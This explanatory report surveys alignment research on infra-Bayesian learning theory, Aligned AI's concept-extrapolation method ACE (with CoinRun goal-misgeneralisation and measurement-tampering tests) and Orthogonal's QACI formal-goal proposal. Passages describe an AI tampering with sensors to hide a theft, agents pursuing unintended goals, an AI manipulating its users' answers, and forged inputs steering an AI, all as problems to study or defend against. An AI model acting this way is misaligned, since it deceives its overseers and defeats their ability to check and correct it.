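One can easily add more hypotheses about a coin, but *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that no learner can give serious weight to every way the real world might be. The learner's environment may also contain other agents at least as complicated as the learner.

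Kosoy and Pathak illustrate the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class and looks for a strategy that does well against the whole class. But that strategy may itself lie outside the class, and if both players use such strategies, each faces an opponent that their assumption rules out. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural, general class that contains strategies for learning about its own members. It remains open despite some progress.

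The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which makes no assumptions about the environment and only requires the learner to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. This works in some simple settings, but in reinforcement learning, where actions affect what happens later, it usually takes an impossible amount of data.

### Choosing the best worst case

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem before ALTER existed. They introduced it in a series of posts that began with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020, and Kosoy explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). The main idea is that a hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis gives each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. The learner assigns no probabilities to the distributions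 in the set, and the environment may switch between them at any time.

The agent judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the action for which this is highest. If *h*(*x*) is the set for action *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward when the outcome is *y*, the best value that the agent can guarantee is

$$V=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

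Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.8. It values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.3, using the lowest possible chance of heads, so it prefers a sure 0.4. A Bayesian who considered every value in that range equally likely would value the bet at 0.55 and take it. The infra-Bayesian values a bet that pays 1 on tails at only 0.2, so it prefers the sure 0.4 to that bet too. But half of each bet together pays 0.5 however the coin lands, and the agent prefers that to the sure 0.4. No single probability of heads could explain these choices, because it would have to be below 0.4 for the agent to reject the bet on heads and above 0.6 for it to reject the bet on tails.

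Learning from evidence is harder with sets of distributions than with single distributions. An agent is shown an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. It has to choose between a "red bet", which pays 1 if the next ball is red or yellow, and a "black bet", which pays 1 if it is black or yellow. The black bet wins two thirds of the time whatever the proportions. The red bet might win only one third of the time, so the agent chooses the black bet.

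Now somebody draws a ball and reveals that it isn't yellow. Both bets would have won on yellow, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. But an agent that just removes yellow from each distribution will change it, because the black bet is now worth 0 in the worst case, where the urn has no black balls, while the red bet is still worth one third.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this reversal by keeping a record of what the plan would have earned if things had gone differently. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution *μ* with a weight *λ*, and a constant *b* that the agent adds to the expected reward. When the agent observes an event *L*, each member changes as follows:

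$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

Here *g* is the reward over the whole history, and (1 − *L*) selects the histories that the observation has ruled out. The update adds their expected reward to the constant. If the urn has *k* yellow balls, the constant is *k*/90 for both bets. The black bet scores (60 − *k*)/90 + *k*/90, which is two thirds for every *k*. The red bet scores 30/90 + *k*/90, which is one third at worst, so the agent keeps the black bet. The agent then rescales the scores, which does not affect the choice. If every set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

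Because the agent evaluates whole plans, it can also handle environments that react to its plan. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000. An argument for taking both is that the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the two plans, including their effect on the prediction, and takes only the opaque box.

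### What the papers prove

Kosoy first worked out detailed regret bounds for bandits in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The learner knows which hypotheses are possible but not which is true. In each round it picks an action, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action. Over *T* rounds, the regret is

$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

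where *V*\* is the best value that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. This is a lower standard than the best possible reward against the adversary's actual choices, which is why a learner can meet it with much weaker assumptions. Kosoy proved that regret need only grow like √*T* for a large class of these problems.

Appel and Kosoy extended the approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which Appel presented that year at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. They allow the adversary to respond to everything that has happened so far, and the learner to receive information beyond its reward. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows like some power of *T* below 1. The paper applies the theory to bandits and to reinforcement learning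 with a finite number of states, and improves on earlier bounds for both. It does not address how long the learner would take to compute its choices.

The hypotheses in the paper can leave out a lot. In one family, each hypothesis recommends one action in each state and guarantees only that, if the agent takes it, the reward plus a score for the next state will average at least a certain amount. Any outcome is possible for every other action.

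Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) is about prediction rather than action. The learner may predict several outcomes at once, and the true rule may allow several. A prediction is correct if it includes what happens and contains nothing the rule forbids. For example, if the rule allows sun or rain tomorrow, "sun or rain" is correct, but "sun, rain or snow" is a mistake even if it rains. The learner sees only the weather, so it is not told that snow was impossible.

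*Ambiguous Online Learning* proves that the best learner's number of mistakes over *N* predictions always stays bounded, grows like √*N* or grows like *N*, depending on the class of rules and ignoring logarithmic factors. Kosoy called the work her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory" when she announced it on LessWrong. When a reader asked why anyone trying to solve alignment should see it as more than a mathematical curiosity, she pointed to her agenda. But she also wrote that she was already more optimistic about other approaches to compositional learning.

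In their October 2026 paper, Kosoy and Pathak address computing time. A learner with low regret is no use if it takes too long to compute each decision. They study a special case in which the reward is a linear function of the action and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The equations limit the adversary but usually leave it some choice.

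Their simplest algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that the learner considers possible for each action. The region starts small. The learner picks the action with the best worst case inside the region, or an action for which the region contains no outcomes yet. It plays the chosen action *n* times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the random error to about 1/√*n*. If the average falls outside the region, the learner expands the region to include it.

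Each expansion increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of expansions grows only like log *n*. In the other blocks of *n* rounds, the learner earns at least about as much as it expected. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret is at most about *n* + *T*/√*n*, or about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> if *n* is *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The learner never has to find out what else the adversary could have done, because options the adversary doesn't use don't add to the learner's regret.

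A better algorithm reduces regret to about √*T*, or roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds, and still runs in polynomial time. No algorithm can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have the same limit. But Kosoy and Pathak prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. They call the result a small step towards the efficient learners they think alignment requires.

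People outside CORAL have started to use the theory too. Through the mentorship programme SPAR, Aryal and colleagues built the first reinforcement learning agent that represents and updates its beliefs in the infra-Bayesian way. It had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment with unknown probabilities, and it took only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The lower regret is not very surprising, since the agent was designed for the worst case. The more useful result is that the update rule can be programmed at all, although so far only for single decisions with a finite number of outcomes.

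### Is the worst case the right standard?

An agent that plans for the worst assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn. This is the usual reply to the common objection that such an agent would be too frightened to do anything, because it might have a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. An agent that has learned this hypothesis will plan accordingly.

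David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism as a scholar on the alignment training programme MATS, raised more detailed doubts. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he left out most of the formalism and asked what the theory had added to the guarantees of classical learning theory, since it was invented mainly to improve on them. In a separate, mostly critical review, he advised newcomers to try the underlying questions in their own way before spending months on the formalism.

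One difficulty is that the guarantee is only a minimum. An agent that has done better than its guarantee can waste the surplus, for example by touching a hot stove, and still end up with at least the guaranteed amount. The reply is that any agent with a rich enough prior must keep exploring, because under some hypothesis touching the stove has hidden benefits. An agent with a perfect model of its environment does not need to explore, but it also never does better than it expected, so it has no surplus to waste. This shows that classical learners have a similar problem, but it does not raise the minimum, which may be too low to be of much use if the true hypothesis leaves almost everything unspecified.

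Matolcsi mentions in *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* that he also explained how the theory leads to the monotonicity principle. The principle concerns Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that reason about which computations the universe carries out. Such an agent can never prefer that a computation not happen. If suffering is a kind of computation, the agent could not want to prevent it, which most people would find unacceptable in an aligned AI. The bandit theorems don't depend on this principle, but an alignment plan that used the extension would have to find a way around it.

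Matolcsi wrote before the results of 2025 and 2026, which provide much of what he found missing. They include explicit regret bounds and an efficient algorithm for linear bandits, a class of problems in which the learner's actions don't affect its later options. The work is still very far from a capable AI system, because the efficient algorithm works only for this class.

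## Why was Aligned AI founded as a company, and what did it produce?

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, left theoretical research to build software that companies might buy. He had trained as a mathematician and spent a decade at the Future of Humanity Institute, working mainly on AI. In EnSpire Oxford's *Dr Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI*, he says that his ideas had become practical enough to implement and that progress in AI made this urgent.

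Armstrong's co-founder, Rebecca Gorman, grew up in Silicon Valley, studied business and philosophy, and was already preparing to start a company. They met through one of his talks, according to *Meet Rebecca Gorman* (Lev-Ram, 2023). Armstrong had argued that an AI system will misjudge what people want if its only evidence is their behaviour.

The company was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*, and Armstrong announced it on 17 February 2022. The EA Forum's entry *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation, but it is registered as an ordinary private limited company. Britain has no separate legal form for benefit corporations, so any binding commitment to a public purpose would have to be in the company's articles of association.

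### The founders' reasons

In March 2022 the founders took questions on the EA Forum, in Armstrong's *We’re Aligned AI, AMA*. A reader called Sawyer asked why Aligned AI wasn't a charity. Gorman answered that when she and Armstrong were doing research together, she used to ask him how alignment methods would get into the AI systems people were building. He would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build them in, and she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" They founded the company in answer to that question.

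Gorman's other reason was recruitment. Many talented people who worry about AI choose to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. She wanted to let them have a commercial career and work on alignment at the same time.

Sawyer also asked whether anyone would buy the product if governments didn't require it. The founders compared it to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers. Engineers would use that software even without regulations, because they don't want their bridges to collapse. Similarly, companies want to avoid the legal settlements and bad publicity that follow when an AI system misbehaves.

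Neither of Gorman's reasons strictly requires a company. A charity can give software away to everybody, and Aligned AI released some of its code for free. But someone still has to adapt and maintain free code for each user, and customers can pay for that. The recruitment argument works only if the company can compete with other technology employers on pay, which is hard for a small startup. The founders also applied for a patent on their main algorithm. A patent helps attract investors, but it could make the method harder for "everybody else" to use.

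### Doubts about the announcement

Armstrong and Gorman said their central problem was value extrapolation, which they later called concept extrapolation, and considered solving it "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". One reader of the announcement, who had followed Armstrong's work for years, downvoted it because it hinted at an exciting development without saying what it was. Armstrong's reply explained his choice of problem better than his belief that he could now solve it. He said the problem was so central that any progress on it would be progress on alignment, and that he and his colleagues had already worked out several of the main concepts.

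Other readers thought this was Eliezer Yudkowsky's old proposal under a new name. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, has an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more, were smarter and had more self-control. Armstrong answered that his approach extrapolates concepts instead of people. A system that has learned a concept in one setting has to extend it to another, and the concept need not involve humans.

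Some readers were more interested in the business. One asked whether the company could already align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and roughly what it would cost. Armstrong suggested contacting Gorman on LinkedIn. Another reader recommended selling alignment together with help on bias and privacy, which companies already wanted, and hiring good salespeople. The founders promised to think about it. A third reader was broadly supportive but worried that the immediate problems of deployment would distract the company from the problems specific to much more capable AI.

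When a reader asked how he would know he had solved the problem, Armstrong said he would need theorems about the algorithm's internal workings as well as observations of its behaviour. He later listed other grounds for confidence, including tests in simpler situations, theoretical arguments about extreme ones, and determined attempts to break the method. Most of what the company later published was tests in simple situations.

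### When two features always coincide

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using labelled photos in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. A classifier that relies on the bird gets every photo right, and so does one that relies only on the background. The labels fit both classifiers equally well, and a network often learns whichever feature is simpler. The two classifiers give different answers on new photos that show, for example, a duck standing on grass.

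Unlike more labelled photos of ducks on ponds, the new photos would help even without labels, because they show that bird and background do not always go together. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines concept extrapolation as reproducing the intended concept on new data, using only labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled examples from the new one.

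Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) starts by training two classifiers to match the labels on the old photos. The two will differ slightly by chance on the new ones. For each new photo, ACE calculates how likely they are to disagree. If one classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3, the chance that only the first labels the photo "waterbird" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If both give 0.95, the chance is about 0.05.

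ACE then takes the *k* photos most likely to produce a disagreement in each direction and trains the classifiers to disagree on them more confidently. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probabilities of "waterbird", training tries to reduce

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in S_{10}}\big[-\ln p_1(x)-\ln(1-p_2(x))\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in S_{01}}\big[-\ln(1-p_1(x))-\ln p_2(x)\big]$$

Here *S*₁₀ contains the *k* photos most likely to be labelled "waterbird" by only the first classifier, and *S*₀₁ contains the *k* most likely to be labelled that way by only the second. The photo with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 adds 0.87 to the sum for *S*₁₀. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, it adds only 0.21. Repeating this many times turns a small accidental difference between the classifiers into two distinct concepts, ideally one for the bird and one for the background.

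The user has to choose *k* by setting a minimum for the mix rate, the share of new examples on which the concepts differ. With 1,000 new photos and a minimum of 10%, split evenly between the two directions, *k* is 50. The loss excludes the other photos, so the classifiers can still agree on a photo of a duck on a pond.

ACE produces candidates, and someone still has to pick the right one, for example by labelling a few of the new photos. A system that acts can also hedge between candidates. The founders gave the example of showing a superintelligent AI videos of happy people to explain what it should preserve. The videos fit the goal "make people happy", but fit "make more videos of happy people" even better. A prudent system would pursue both goals, which is safer than pursuing only the videos.

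### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game that OpenAI researchers created in 2018 to test how well AI agents cope with unfamiliar levels, as Kahn (2023) explains in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*. Every level has a new layout. The agent starts at the left, avoids lava and monsters, and receives a reward only for getting the coin. If the coin is always at the far right, an agent that tries to go right earns the same reward as one that tries to get the coin. Other researchers turned this into a test of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

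Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a baseline agent that just moved or jumped to the right at random, which often ran into the coin by accident.

The ACE agent had the same kind of training and then explored 50 of the new levels without rewards. From its first 50 time steps in each, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. The prudent version of the agent maximised the average of the two. In the other version, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each reward function and chose the correct function. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps with that function as its reward.

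| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The best ACE agent improved on the baseline by more than four times as much as the standard agent did. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels, about a third fewer than the standard agent's 41%, so the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result.

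The agents' behaviour is better evidence that ACE changed the goal than their scores are. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin. The standard agent then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The comparison is slightly unfair because the standard agent had no extra practice on the new levels. But 100,000 steps is very few compared with 200 million, and practice at going right would not teach an agent to turn back.

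The human choice matters more than the publicity suggested. Kahn reported the 72% result without mentioning the choice, and Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, omitted both the choice and the scores. Only the prudent agent needed no human help, and it got the coin 65% of the time. However, choosing between two images takes a person very little effort, and a method that reduces a misunderstanding to one easy question would be useful if it worked elsewhere.

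A reader on LessWrong argued that the most dangerous systems should solve this problem themselves. Any AI that can do science would notice that the coin had moved, see that two goals fitted its past rewards, and run an experiment or ask someone. But by then the agent may already have the goal of going right. It could understand that its designers meant the coin and still have no reason to pursue it.

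### Testing ACE more widely

In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues called ACE proprietary and did not explain how it worked, so nobody else could repeat the experiment. Oliver Daniels, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and five co-authors published the training rule in 2025, with Daniels as lead author. The co-authors included Armstrong and Gorman, who gave Aligned AI as their affiliation. The company paid for part of the work, and a patent was pending, according to the paper.

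Daniels and colleagues used six datasets of images and text in which two concepts coincided perfectly in the labelled examples. They then varied the true mix rate, the share of new examples on which the concepts differed, from 10% to 100%. They mainly compared their method with DivDis, which makes the classifiers' predictions statistically independent, and D-BAT, which makes them disagree as much as possible. DivDis did best when the concepts differed on half of the new examples, and D-BAT when they differed on all of them.

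ACE did better than both of them when its assumed minimum was correct and close to the true mix rate. With a minimum of 10%, it was the best method at a mix rate of 10% but became less accurate as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it was the best at 50% and above but did poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues used the correct answers to match classifiers to concepts, so these scores measure whether the classifiers had found the two concepts, not whether ACE can identify which one people meant.

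They also tried an easier bird problem, in which a few labelled photos did show birds against the "wrong" background. A classifier trained in the ordinary way identified 84.7% of birds correctly on average, but only 51.1% in the worst combination of bird and background. ACE with a minimum of 50% raised these figures to 92.8% and 70.9%. DivDis scored slightly lower, at 91.0% and 67.7%. ACE's advantage was clearest in learning the other concept, the background, which its second classifier identified correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for DivDis.

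A test on measurement tampering was more closely related to alignment. In the illustrative case, an AI system guards a diamond, and several sensors report whether the diamond is still there. The sensors are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones the system may have interfered with them to hide a theft. So "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" coincide in training, as bird and background did. This time, nobody has to choose between the two classifiers, because the system tampers only to hide bad outcomes. If they disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome is more trustworthy.

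Daniels and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranked a real success above a fake one. The best method, which looks for evidence of tampering, scored 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on a dataset of generated stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE did much better than the simpler baselines but worse than the best method. ACE used none of the untrusted measurements. That could help against an AI system too skilled to leave traces of failed tampering, although the models tested were small, with 350 million and about one billion parameters.

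ACE can fail if the user sets the minimum mix rate too high, because it then forces the classifiers to disagree about examples on which the real concepts agree. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderately strong one on realistic ones. But this method takes many trial runs, and they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off, which a real user wouldn't have.

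The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant, such as how bright the new photos are, while still classifying the labelled ones correctly. ACE would then offer a person two candidates, neither of which was the intended concept. This is a more serious problem for alignment than a badly chosen minimum, because the concepts that matter most, such as human wellbeing, are much harder to check than the concept of a bird.

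Another limitation is that ACE needs examples from the new setting before it can adapt. Armstrong told Kahn that the CoinRun agent made good progress with about half of its 50 levels, and that the company hoped to reduce the number needed to zero. Kahn mentions the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona in 2018, and attributes the accident to training data that showed pedestrians only on crosswalks. To prevent such an accident, a system would have to recognise a pedestrian the first time one appeared outside a crosswalk.

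### Products, money and current status

The company's other products had less to do with a theory of agents. In 2022 it released a free program that screens prompts for attempts to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. It later developed faAIr, which measures gender bias in language models, and EquitAI, which makes them produce text without such bias. The two bias tools won a CogX prize in September 2023. Both founders also list ClassifAI among the methods that became products.

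In August 2023 Gorman told Lev-Ram that the company was building an alternative to OpenAI and had more sales inquiries than it could handle. She suggested to Kahn that ACE could be useful in robotics and content moderation. Armstrong told EnSpire Oxford that his most satisfying moment in business was turning an idea into a product and selling it, so the company made at least one sale, but the inquiries are little evidence of how much it earned.

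The founders also worked on policy. According to the London Futurists podcast, Gorman advised the EU, the UN, the OECD and the British Parliament. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which she and Armstrong helped write, argues that the law should deal with algorithms that change people's preferences.

By September 2023, Aligned AI had closed a $730,000 funding round with angel investors, who received about 3% of the company at a valuation of $24 million. Gorman says in EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* that the founders also used their own resources and had received no help from grants or competitions. Armstrong mentioned that they were applying for British research tax credits.

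Gorman was chief executive and Armstrong was chief technology officer. In March 2022 they were looking for a principal machine learning engineer and other senior staff, and Gorman later said she had recruited Sophia Metz, an entrepreneur. The research depended heavily on outside collaborators. Across the CoinRun and ACE papers, only Armstrong and Gorman gave the company as their affiliation.

Companies House lists the company as active, with an address in Thame, near Oxford. The latest confirmation statement on file, a yearly check that a company's registered details are correct, is from 28 March 2024, and the latest accounts run to the end of 2022. The company's last dated activity is the ACE paper of September 2025.

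## What did Orthogonal set out to do, and what became of it?

ACE, Aligned AI's method, needs examples from each new setting and usually a person to pick the right concept. Tamsin Leake wanted to give AI a goal that needed neither, because it would be written entirely in mathematics. Leake had been living on an individual grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and in April 2023 announced Orthogonal, a nonprofit based in Europe, to work on the idea.

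In the announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". Several researchers intended to join full time, and several more were considering it. With enough money, Orthogonal would also hire people for other work in agent foundations and run a fellowship to let newcomers find out whether the research suited them. Leake hoped to exchange ideas with MIRI, whose view of the danger Orthogonal largely shared. If AI companies ever slowed down to buy time for alignment, Leake wanted that time to be used for Orthogonal's research.

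The announcement received few comments on LessWrong. One reader at first dismissed the group, expecting it to get stuck for the same reasons as MIRI. After reading more, the reader still thought Orthogonal was unlikely to make a difference, but found its ideas unusual enough to donate $15,000.

### A goal written in mathematics

Leake, who posts under the username carado, set out the plan in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* on 5 May 2023. The plan was to write a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. Nearly everything Orthogonal published was about the goal.

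The argument for using mathematics is that words leave room for interpretation, so a much more capable AI could choose whichever reading of "human wellbeing" made its job easiest. Leake wrote in a later comment that only fully formal definitions would keep their meaning for any kind of AI.

Nobody can write down human values as a formula. Leake's solution, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), was to write a formula for what a particular person would conclude about those values if given as long as necessary to think. It is "counterfactual" because the person never receives the question in reality.

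Some of this came from PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out who launched it and pursues the goals that person had before the launch. Leake did not expect Kosoy's wider agenda to produce results in time. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake writes that the aim is to "hack together the minimum viable world-saving machine". The dialogue, which borrows its characters from a Japanese animated series, is the easiest introduction to the details.

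### Asking a question in the past

QACI works as follows:

1. Before the AI starts, a person generates a very large file of random data and opens it.
2. If the file looks like noise, the person does nothing more. If it contains a readable question, the person works on it for a fixed period, perhaps a week, and saves an answer with a distinctive signature.
3. The formula covers every world that a computer could simulate, and picks out the places where the file occurs.
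4. It replaces the file there with a question of the same length, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions, followed by zeros.
5. It follows the altered world forward to the signed answer.

In reality, the file contains only noise and nobody answers a question. The question appears only in the formula, and the AI has to estimate what the answer would have been.

Setting the question in the past prevents one kind of manipulation. An AI that asks its users what they want has a reason to influence their answers, because some would make its task easier. With QACI, the week ends before the AI starts, and the AI does not write the question.

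A week is too short to work out what a superintelligent AI should do, so the person can use their answer to ask for another round. For example, they might spend the first round writing notes and ask for those notes to be the question in the second. Every round starts with the same person at the same moment, who knows nothing of the other rounds except what the notes contain. The person can also ask for a calculation far too long for any real computer and have the result passed on. The rounds continue until one produces a function that scores every possible action. The AI then looks for the action with the highest score.

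Leake regards this as a version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Many things could go wrong over thousands of rounds. For example, the person might be hit by a truck before finishing one. Leake proposes sending the same notes to several parallel rounds, so that later rounds can ignore a missing or garbled answer.

### What the formula contains

Leake wrote out the mathematics later in 2023 with Julia Persson, also of Orthogonal. They model the world as a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum algorithm, and assume that one of these algorithms reproduces our physics. A world-state is the state of the machine at one step of its calculation.

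The weight of step *n* is proportional to 1/*n*², so step 1,000 gets a millionth of the weight of step 1. If the weight halved at every step instead, step 1,000 would get less than one part in 10³⁰⁰, and a world as old as ours would count for practically nothing.

The formula then has to find the file, or "blob", in a world-state. Let *ω* be the world-state and *b* the blob. The formula considers pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. The first splits the world-state into the blob and everything else, called *τ*, and the second puts them back together. A pair is valid only if

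$$f(\omega)=(b,\tau),\qquad g(b,\tau)=\omega,\qquad f(g(b',\tau))=(b',\tau)$$

where the last condition must hold for every string *b*′ of the same length as *b*. It ensures that the programs can replace the blob with any question and find that question again.

Leake's dialogue uses the grid of Conway's Game of Life as its example of a world. In a simplified example with a single row of eight cells, the row is 00101110 and the blob is 101. Program *f* reads the third, fourth and fifth cells as the blob and keeps the other five as *τ*. To ask the question 011, program *g* puts those digits in the same three cells, giving 00011110, and *f* then reads 011 back. A program that ignored the row and always returned 101 would appear to find the blob, but it would fail the last condition because it would still return 101 after the replacement.

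A blob this short would turn up by chance about 125,000 times in a random row of a million cells. A particular string of 40 digits would have about a one in a million chance of appearing there. Leake therefore wants a file of several gigabytes.

Many valid pairs of programs may exist, so each gets a weight. Leaving out some details, it is

$$K(f,g)\times \underset{b'}{\mathrm{average}}\left[\frac{S(\omega,\,g(b',\tau))}{t_f+t_g}\right]$$

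*K* is larger for simpler programs, *t* is the time each program takes to run, and *S* measures how much of the past the original and altered world-states share. The weight is therefore greater for simple, fast programs that replace the file without changing much of the history before it.

Leake and Persson add further restrictions to make the right file easier to find. The AI also receives two large collections of data, one from before the question file was created and one from after, and the question has to lie between them in time. The collections might include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and the AI's own code. Once the formula has a valid way of reading answers, it uses the nearest matching moments, because other AI systems might produce false answers in the distant future.

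Different ways of locating the question and answer can lead to different scoring functions. In the simplest version, the final score of an action *a* is their weighted average:

$$U(a)=\sum_h w_h\,s_h(a)$$

Here *s*ₕ is the scoring function that results from hypothesis *h*, and *w*ₕ is that hypothesis's weight. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.6 and gives action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.7. The other has a weight of 0.4 and gives them scores of 0.1 and 0.8. The AI would choose A if it used only the likelier hypothesis, but the weighted average favours B, by 0.74 to 0.58. Averaging means that an action that scores well on several hypotheses can beat one that scores very high on the likeliest but very low on another. Leake later explained that this was why the person returns a scoring function instead of naming an action.

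Leake and Persson's formalisation consists of definitions, with no theorem showing that the formula would find the right person. It specifies what several of its parts must do without saying how to build them. For instance, the signature must be easy for people to compute but infeasible for the AI, however clever it is. They suggest using a quantum computer for the signature and restricting the AI to ordinary computers, but that restriction may be difficult to enforce against a superintelligent AI.

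### Could the formula find the wrong file?

The formula searches an enormous number of possible worlds, and some will contain the file by accident. The dialogue treats these matches as noise that should mostly cancel out when the formula averages the scores. That is reasonable if the real file has enough of the total weight, but nobody has shown that it would.

Deliberate forgeries are a more serious problem. The formula relies on an idealised prior that gives some weight to every computable world and more to simpler ones. In the standard version, the universal prior, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 290-bit program gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight as a 300-bit one.

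Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such a prior may be "malign", as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent beings develop. These beings might realise that someone elsewhere is using the prior to make decisions, and try to influence those decisions by producing the data that person is looking for. In QACI, they would forge the question file and answer with a scoring function that served their own goals. If their forgery were simpler to describe than the real file, it could dominate the average.

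*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes the reasoning as hard to accept. *Malign prior arguments*, a list of posts on the subject, shows that people were still debating it in April 2025, including Matolcsi, the critic of infra-Bayesianism. A forgery would be a serious problem for QACI because the AI in the basic design takes only one action and then stops. It never receives the person's real answer, so it could not detect a forgery by comparing it with that answer.

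A possible defence in the dialogue is a bargaining rule called Rose, which Appel, of Kosoy's team, proposed to make threats between agents with different goals less effective. Rose could reduce what a forger gains by threatening damage, but a forger with most of the weight would still have most of the influence.

Leake later treated the malign prior as a central problem in designing a goal. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* (2024) proposes replacing the prior over programs with an epistemic state prior, which assigns probabilities to what the user believes about different statements. These beliefs should be fairly but not perfectly consistent, because a perfectly consistent person would know every theorem. Users could help by describing themselves. In Leake's example, a user claims to be 90% certain of repeating a piece of text when asked to.

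The size of such a prior would depend on how much information a person's beliefs contain rather than on program length, so there might be no simulated worlds for forgers to live in. But one version needs a prior over rules of inference, which Leake worried would amount to a prior over programs again. Leake calls most of the post's mathematics "pseudomath" and offers it as a sketch for others to improve.

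Leake had also considered infra-Bayesianism, but shared the common worry that an infra-Bayesian agent might never act. Leake conceded in the post that this might be a misunderstanding, and it probably was, given the usual reply to that worry.

### Would the answer be any good?

Even if the formula finds the right person, others must be able to accept that person's answer. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer*, an April 2024 defence of QACI, asked whether people like Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had bad values, or good values and bad judgement. The essay's writer was 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough. The commenter was uncomfortable even with an AI acting on the commenter's own extrapolated values, because someone given control of the universe might come to want different things, and preferred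 to design a process of discussion that most people could trust and point the AI at that.

Leake's later and better answer is that QACI needs only one reasonable person or small group. They can use the extra rounds to design a fairer process and hand the decision over to it, so they do not have to settle morality themselves. This replaces a mathematical problem with the easier one of choosing someone trustworthy. Leake suggested the researchers Joe Carlsmith and Wei Dai as examples. But whoever is chosen would be making the most important decision in history in very strange circumstances, and nobody could check the result before the AI acted on it.

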